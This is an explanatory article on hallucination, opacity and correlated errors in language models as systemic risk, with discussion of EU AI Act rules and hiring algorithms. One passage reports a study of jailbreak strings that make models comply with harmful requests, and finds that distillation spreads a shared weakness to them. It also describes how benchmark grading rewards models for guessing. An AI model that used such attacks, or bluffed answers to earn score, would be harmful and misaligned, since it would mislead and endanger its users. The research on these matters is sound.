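# Hallucination and opacity in language models as sources of systemic risk, and whether logic-based hybrids reduce it

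## Hallucination, opacity and systemic risk: the terms and the argument

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and hospitals, banks, employers, law firms and software companies build services on them. The models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present false or unsupported statements as fact. They are also opaque, which means people often cannot tell why a model gave an output, what its developers built it from, or which services depend on it.

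For a single user, hallucination and opacity are nuisances, occasionally serious ones, but when many institutions rely on the same few models, one fault could reach all of them at once. *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), a submission by the Dutch organisation ALLAI to an EU consultation on general-purpose AI (GPAI), argues that models are becoming fewer, larger and more general, that they fail unexpectedly, that people understand them poorly, and that at scale they can become "singular points of failure" for countless applications. Such failures would pose a systemic risk, meaning the risk that a whole system, and not just one of its parts, stops working properly. Some engineers propose joining the models to formal logic so that a program can check what they produce.

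The word "unreliable" blurs the difference between how often systems err and how often they err together. The difference matters here because a remedy that makes errors less frequent may not change how often systems err together.

### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. After "The chemical symbol for gold is", nearly all the probability falls on "Au". After "Adam Kalai was born on", the probability is spread over many dates, but the program still draws one, and the resulting sentence is as fluent and as firmly worded as the one about gold.

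Developers set these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a "base model" to a huge body of text so that its probabilities match the patterns there. In post-training, they adjust the base model, often using human or automated feedback, to make it more useful and usually also to make it hallucinate less. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to both stages. Their running example is Kalai's birthday. They told DeepSeek-V3, a strong openly available model of the time, to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

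Their account of pretraining compares two tasks: generating a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Generation turns out to be the harder one, because anyone who has a generating model can also use it as a judge. Split all plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Now classify each item with the language model, counting it as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of wrong classifications err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The rate err at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

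err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model puts on the statements above the threshold and the probability that the training text puts on them. Ordinary pretraining drives δ towards zero, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the fit as long as a gap remains. So a well-trained base model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice that at which it would misjudge statements. When no pattern predicts a fact, the model can judge statements about it no better than chance, so err_iiv approaches one half and the lower bound on err approaches one.

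This explains why models rarely misspell words, since spelling follows patterns, but often get obscure dates wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary of the work, uses pet photos as an analogy. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo.

A sharper result holds for such patternless facts: a base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved this in a simpler setting, and the 2025 paper extends it to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. A base model has no trouble with Einstein's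 birthday, which appears many times in the training text. But if 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, say in an obituary, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Hallucination has other causes besides missing facts. A model may be poorly suited to a task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, partly because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Training text also contains errors, which models reproduce.

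That last cause matters here because a mistake in text that several developers used for training would tend to appear in all their models. Invented facts can differ between models. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. The theory therefore predicts that models will make errors, but not whether they will make the same ones.

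### Why the errors survive further training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave abstentions partial credit at best.

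OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the older model higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The fix that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right. The expected score for answering is

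p − (1−p) · t/(1−t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, a slip). At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it pays. At 70% it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and "I don't know" is the better response. Even the mild threshold t = 0.5, where an error costs one point, reverses the SimpleQA ranking: per hundred questions, o4-mini falls to −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini to −4. (Neither model had instructions to aim at such a threshold, so this only illustrates the scoring.)

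Hallucination is therefore not strictly inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates, but it is not very useful. Letting a model search the web reduces errors, but when the search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards guessing.

### Rates in late 2026

Rates have improved a good deal since that paper. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy,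 with 79% of answers correct. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm has revised the test since its launch, so the comparison is rough.

Different models lead on hallucination. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each. The rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. A model that small cannot hold many obscure facts, so it must reach its low rate mostly by declining. Accuracy and restraint are separate properties, and a buyer can infer little about one from the other.

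Language models also still get easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival company's model got the best score, 92.4%. A chatbot may answer the same sum correctly on most attempts and then get it wrong under identical conditions. This is awkward for an institution in a way that an average rate does not convey, because a successful trial run does not guarantee that the next answer will be right.

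### Three kinds of opacity

When people call a model opaque, they usually mean that its workings are opaque. A model calculates its output using billions of numbers set by training rather than by a person. Engineers can inspect all of these numbers and still be unable to explain a particular answer in a way that a doctor or judge could check. An institution can measure how often a model errs on a sample of questions, but it therefore has little way to tell which future answers will be wrong.

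Opacity of origins is the lack of public information about what a model was trained on. Developers seldom publish their full training data, and they may train on the outputs of another company's model without announcing it. If someone uses a second model to check the first and both learned from the same flawed text, the check is less reliable than it seems, and the user can find this out only by testing the two side by side.

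Opacity of dependence means that it is hard to know who relies on a model. A clinic may buy note-taking software from a vendor that rents a model from a cloud company. The clinic may not know which model the software uses, and the vendor can switch models without the doctors noticing. Without a register of such arrangements, nobody can say in advance how many clinics a fault in one model would affect.

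These can occur separately. A model with published weights (its trained numbers) and published training data would have clear origins, but its workings would remain obscure. A perfect explanation of a single answer would not show how many other institutions received the same one. This limits what to expect of formal logic, which can make the reasons for one decision explicit but does not show which services share a model.

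### What makes a risk systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where the classic case is a bank run that spreads from one bank to the next. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) adapt it to AI in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They draw four criteria from older definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale, meaning that the harm affects a large part of a system. The second is that the harm is collective, so that an institution or a social function breaks down and the damage exceeds the sum of individual losses. The third is that the harm may be irreversible. The fourth is that it arises from complexity, above all from connections through which a local failure can spread in ways that are hard to foresee. None of the criteria has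 a numerical threshold, so applying them takes judgment.

The same authors distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise:

- **Single model.** Many services adopt one model, and its faults appear in all of them. Their example is a biased model whose errors carry over into hiring, lending and content moderation.
- **Multiple models.** Separate models fail in step, for instance because their developers used similar data or designs.
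- **Model and platform.** A large platform builds a model into its service and amplifies the output, as when a social network spreads generated images.
- **Model and institution.** A government, court or bank builds a model into its decisions and so entrenches its errors, as with predictive policing that reproduces past bias.

The first two levels describe what other researchers call algorithmic monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

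Hacker and colleagues conclude that hallucination generally counts as a systemic risk on their criteria, because it can produce so many falsehoods that people lose trust in their sources, including evidence in court. A single error does not qualify, whether it is trivial, like a wrong birthday, or grave, like ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man was involved in child murder. Millions of unrelated errors could accumulate and cause this loss of trust without any two institutions failing at the same moment. The argument about single points of failure also requires the errors to coincide, which evidence of their volume does not establish.

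### Whether EU law counts hallucination

The question matters legally because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65) of the Act, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reprints, a risk must meet three conditions to count as systemic. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be capable of spreading at scale along the value chain, from the provider of a model to the businesses that build on it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

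The obstacle is that hallucination is hard to call specific to the strongest models, because it becomes rarer as models advance. Hacker and colleagues cite one study that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. They see a narrow counterargument, that an advanced model may word its falsehoods more convincingly and attach plausible but misleading sources, so that people act on them more readily, but they doubt that this argument is strong. The EU's separate Digital Services Act can cover hallucinations, but only where a very large platform or search engine builds a model into its service.

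The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues write that the Code explicitly recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk, but Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object that the Code's list of systemic risks omits hallucination.

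Appendix 1.3.2 lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible *sources* of systemic risk. Appendix 1.3.3 adds a lack of explainability or transparency, and the number of a model's business users and end-users. Appendix 1.4 names four *specified* systemic risks, and hallucination is not among them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, requires providers always to assess these four risks. They must also compile other candidate risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and analyse their sources. Providers therefore consider hallucination only at this second step, as a possible source of systemic risk. Li and colleagues are right about the list of risks. Hacker and colleagues are right that providers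 have to consider hallucination, but they blur the difference between a source and a risk.

In a statement accompanying the online text, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, because the definition depends on frontier capabilities. An older, cheaper model used in the software of a thousand clinics could fall outside the definition, yet it would clearly be a candidate for single-model risk under the criteria of Hacker and colleagues.

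### Why correlation matters

Suppose 100 institutions each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures that day is one, whether or not the failures are related. If the institutions fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one component and fail exactly when it does, that chance is 1%, because all 100 fail together.

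In a more realistic mixed case, half of each institution's risk comes from its own mishaps and half from a component they all share. The correlation between any two institutions is then about 0.5, and the chance of ten or more failing together is 0.5%, still tens of thousands of times the figure for independent failures.

The example also shows why improving average reliability is no substitute for making institutions' failures independent. With full dependence, a tenfold improvement in reliability lowers the chance of mass failure from 1% to 0.1%. That is a worthwhile gain, but mass failure is still about ten thousand times more likely than among independent institutions without the improvement.

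The general relation is a standard formula for the variance of an average. Let there be N systems, let s² be the variance of one system's error, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two systems. The variance of their average error is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by N². There are N variances of size s², and N(N−1) covariances that average rs². Rearranged, this gives

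(1−r)s²/N + rs².

Adding systems shrinks the first term towards zero because independent errors cancel, which is the familiar benefit of diversification. The second term does not contain N, so this part of the aggregate error remains however many similar systems are added. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call it a floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, and we will call it the risk floor.

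They also measured this floor in an experiment with seven language models making trading decisions. They isolated the part of each model's behaviour that did not respond to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010. At the resulting correlation of a little under 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of such models reduces error no more than averaging about two independent ones. The result is specific to those models and trading tasks, and is not direct evidence about medicine or law.

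Correlation between failures increases expected harm when harm grows faster than the number of failures. This can happen when patients cannot go to the next hospital because it is down too, or when every employer wrongly rejects the same applicant. If the harm from each failure just adds up, a hundred failures in one day are as bad as one failure a day for a hundred days. Correlated systems also succeed together, and agreement on a correct answer can be useful. Whether correlation does harm therefore depends on what the errors are and whether people have an alternative.

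### The proposed remedy and the claims to test

The remedy is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, architecture, which joins a language model to explicit rules, a solver or a proof checker. A solver uses logic to determine whether a set of formal statements can all be true, and a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. Before either can work, a person or program must translate ordinary language into formal statements, a step called formalization. A language model often does this translation, so errors can enter before the logic begins. The check can also catch only errors about matters the formal rules address. The system's coverage is the share of the model's errors that concern those matters.

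The case for hybrids as an answer to systemic risk needs four claims to be true.

1. **Errors persist and are hard to predict.** The theory of Kalai and colleagues and the rates of late 2026 support persistence. What remains open is whether institutions catch the errors before they do damage.
2. **The errors are correlated.** Systems in different institutions must go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce, either because they share a model or because separate models resemble one another. High error rates alone are no evidence of this.
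3. **The correlation harms whole systems.** Joint failure must do damage that the same number of scattered failures would not do, for example by closing off every alternative at once.
4. **Formal logic reduces that harm.** A hybrid that makes each institution's errors rarer would satisfy only part of this claim. It must also make simultaneous failure rarer or less damaging, and it could do the reverse if many institutions adopt the same faulty rules or the same faulty translation into logic.

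## Different models that give the same wrong answers

Buying models from different companies avoids dependence on a single model, but it helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do by giving many models the same exam and comparing their wrong answers.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using three data sets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For the third data set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions (1,800 pairs), and the researchers rated 450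 of the pairs by hand.

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement rate doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, where questions have four options, the figures were 60% and 33%. All pairs on the Hugging Face questions and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

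The résumé ratings have no wrong options to match, so the researchers took the gap between each model's rating and the human rating, and correlated these gaps across models. They then ran a regression on each data set to see which pairs of models had the most similar errors.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
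| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.3 to 1.4 points | +5.4 to 5.5 points | +0.02 to 0.03 |
| Extra effect when both are | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.04 |

On HELM, shared wrong answers depend more on the models' accuracy than on whether the same company made them. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. The same calculation for Hugging Face gives 45%. The résumé correlations are probably overestimates, because whenever the human rater misjudged a résumé, all the models appear to have erred in the same direction.

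Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, stood out for how closely their errors matched. They were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, all but about four. Two Meta models, one built from the other, matched on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have got nearly the same errors from each, and could have found this out only by comparing their answers.

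Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by luck. Their score subtracts this expected agreement c_exp from the observed agreement c_obs and rescales the rest:

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The similarity measure is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one of the two exams.

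The trend was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions. The base version of one small model, Falcon3, scored 0.02 to 0.04 against two rivals of similar accuracy. The instruction-trained versions scored about 0.16 to 0.17. Companies may use similar instruction data, which would explain this, but the researchers did not establish the cause. The errors that more accurate models still make overlap more, but these models may fail together less often in total because each fails less often.

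### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, so one of three versions can fail without harm. This depends on the teams making different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs can fail on the same inputs even if the teams never speak to each other.

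The explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. A version's overall failure rate p is the average of θ over all inputs. Now pick two versions separately. On any one input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

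P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

If the versions were independent overall, the chance would be p² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on its own random half of those and on no others. Each version's failure rate p is then 5%, so two versions that failed independently across all inputs would both fail on 0.25% of them. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs and ten times as many. Five versions would all fail on 0.31% of inputs, ten thousand times the rate if failures were independent.

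John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Writing multiple versions of a program, known as N-version programming, is now back in use. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Similar models writing all the versions would have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

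*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to teams that use different methods, which lowers the chance of joint failure. For two methods A and B, a covariance replaces the variance, and the chance that both fail is p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Diversity therefore helps when it changes which inputs are hard, and using products from different companies does not guarantee that.

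The Eckhardt–Lee model explains why two systems both fail, but not why they give the same wrong answer. Something must draw them both to that particular error, such as a misconception in the text they both learned from. On a multiple-choice exam, the cause could also be a feature of the exam itself.

### Faulty answer keys, tempting options and free text

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Faulty keys could explain all the excess agreement that Kim and colleagues found only if they affected about 34% of the questions both models missed on Hugging Face and 40% on HELM, assuming that models always agree on those questions and agree at the chance rate on the rest. That seems far too many for an average pair of models. It is less implausible for the best models, because faulty questions make up a larger share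 of the few they are marked wrong on. Faulty keys could therefore be part of the reason that agreement rises with accuracy.

Goel and colleagues found evidence that wrong answer keys are not the main reason models agree on wrong answers. A question with a wrong key looks very hard because few models give the official answer, but similarity between models was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the others. The check averaged over models of all abilities, so the result may not hold for the strongest. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models tested got the same six wrong. Flawed questions or shared misconceptions could explain this, but the sample was too small to tell.

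Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may choose them more often. This matters little to a customer, because a falsehood that misleads every model is a shared failure whatever makes it tempting. But the use of tempting options limits how far exam results apply to practice, since a doctor dictating notes does not give the model a list of plausible mistakes to choose from, as an exam writer does.

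The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill explains. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, but only a slight pattern remained without one very small model. This is evidence against large blocks of knowledge that some models have and others lack. It is not evidence against the Eckhardt–Lee explanation, because these correlations don't measure how hard a question is for all models at once.

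Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a large pool fails on the same question. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. Random guessing would almost certainly have produced the same result, because the chance that 52 models guessing among four options would all miss a given question is about one in three million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on 10 of them.

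On open-ended mathematics, all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a large group fails together. These counts are small, and the answer key may be wrong for some of the problems that every model failed. Five language models graded the written science answers, and they may share errors too.

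Chen's results show that the models fail together in free text, but not that they write the same falsehood. The three chatbots mentioned earlier, for example, each invented a different title for Kalai's dissertation. A user who compared those answers would at least see that they disagreed, but would get no such warning if the errors matched.

### Voting and cross-checking in 2026

Newer models still tend to give the same wrong answers, which makes voting among them less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

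Many companies use one model to check another, but the check is weaker when both models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy.

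Adding more judge models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judge models. N judges with correlation r are worth about N/(1 + (N−1)r) independent ones, so these nine are worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on those items came from reporting a contradiction that wasn't there, so the judges shared a bias as well as finding the same items hard.

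Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether it helps to pair models from different families. Their test used 15 open models and the rate at which two models both accept a false statement. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation r, this rate is

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)).

Each model's verdict was read from its internal activity with two kinds of simple classifier. With one classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for about half of joint acceptance, so a modest cut in correlation reduces joint acceptance only a little, and a partner from another family may be less accurate. Joint acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so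 a buyer would learn more from testing particular pairs than from knowing which families the models belong to.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried a logical check that needs no answer key. They presented models with opposed claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". The check detects an error when a model accepts both claims, but not when it accepts only the false one, because it hasn't contradicted itself. Depending on the method, the check detected between 5% and 78% of the shared errors.

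Choosing models for diversity brings some benefit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured similarity among 38 models by compressing pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts together. Answers with a similar structure compress better together. Pairs with less in common also shared slightly fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated exams, after adjusting for tempting wrong options by using the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would match anyway. When five-model groups chosen for diversity took a majority vote, they gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for comparison groups of equal capability. This removes about one error in ten, though Tieman and Markou remark that these models offer little diversity to exploit.

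### Shared data and shared teachers

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied models that give yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether to approve a loan. They asked whether a developer with one data set can train k accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person, and found that it depends on where the errors come from.

If the data contain nobody from some small group, all k models may reject a qualified member of that group, however large k is. If the group is 0.1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it entirely, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Only more data helps, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing it. To reduce the chance that all k models fail together to γ, the developer must increase the amount of data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

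Errors can also come from the random numbers that training uses, and then retraining on the same data does help. Let q be the chance that a single model misjudges a given person. Let ρ be the chance that its verdict changes when the data change but the random numbers stay the same. If q is below one half, then for a share of at least 1−√ρ of possible data sets, the chance that k separately trained models all misjudge the person is at most

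(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the bound is 0.2^k, or 0.03% for five models. The proof covers simple classifiers, not chatbots, but missing data poses a similar problem for chatbots. Their developers draw heavily on the same public web, so they all lack the information missing from it.

Some models share a teacher as well as data. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether distillation spreads weaknesses. Their attacks were strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, get a model to comply. They estimated how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply, rather than how often attacks succeed on each model.

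The average for eight models from five providers was 5.4 attacks. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Such falls could partly result from each model becoming easier to break. But in a third group, of ten small models, individual resistance fell by only 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%. The study shows that models sold under different names can acquire a common weakness that tests of each model alone would largely miss. It covers deliberate attacks, so it is not evidence that distillation makes models hallucinate the same things.

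### Forecasts, and whether the errors reach people

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probabilities of 568 events, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes are now known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to one forecaster with some noise.

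The figure overstates the models' shared bias because their errors are all measured against the same outcomes. If two forecasters independently picked a random number between 40% and 60% for each question, and half the events happened, their errors would correlate at about 0.99. All three models overestimated how often events happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is firmer evidence of a shared bias.

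Spiro also tested whether such errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast before the launch with its forecast after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no clear influence of the models (coefficient 0.023, 95% interval −0.027 to 0.073).

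This is weak evidence of safety. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The three models were not yet available in early 2023, so forecasters could at most have consulted a predecessor. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, with an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. People with less experience may defer to a chatbot more readily.

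Before ChatGPT, the community overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subject areas as the models do, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. This suggests that influence may have run the other way, with the models learning these biases from human writing, but five data points are only weak evidence.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate what shared errors would do to applicants. In the simulation, several firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. They measured systemic rejection, the share of applicants whom every firm turns down. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, this share would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, it was about 20%.

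Using different models still greatly reduced systemic rejection, where every firm rejects the same applicant. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the other 75%. Systemic rejection was somewhat more common with models from one company, or with the newest model from each company, than with randomly chosen models, but far less common than with a single shared model.

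Random ranking is a useful baseline but not a good target, because twenty flawless recruiters filling the same job would also agree on the best quarter of applicants and reject everyone else. The 20% therefore measures agreement between the models, and it includes people a careful human would also reject.

A second simulation came closer to measuring harm because it used the human ratings as a standard and let each firm hire only one person. When all firms used the same model, the applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to find a job than when firms used different models. Firms did best with the newest models because these were individually more accurate, even though their errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models.

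The effects on applicants were mixed. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the same favoured people received many offers and could choose. But applying to 30 firms instead of one only about doubled an applicant's chance of being hired, compared with a roughly sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random. The number of jobs was fixed, so correlation changed who was hired but not how many people were. Real employers also differ in what they want and how they use a score, so field data from one vendor's customers are a harder test.

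## One vendor's screening models at 156 employers

From December 2018 to December 2022, 156 employers screened job applicants with models from a single vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the models scored their play. These models generate no text, so they can't hallucinate, but the case is relevant to whether employers that share a supplier reject the same people, as in the simulated job market above, and what harm follows if they do.

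*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor's records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. It is the first study to follow real applicants across several employers that screened with one vendor's algorithms.

### How pymetrics screened applicants

The 16 games measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a client, pymetrics used the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as examples of whom to recommend, and random profiles from its database as examples of whom not to recommend. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend".

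On average, 41.8% of applications fell below that line. Each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended. The study therefore counts "do not recommend" as a rejection, though it has no data on whom the employers hired.

Two employers' decisions could be linked because they used the same model. Employers shared 42 models, and a rejection at one company guaranteed a rejection at another using the same model. But very few people applied to two companies that shared a model, so this explains little of what follows.

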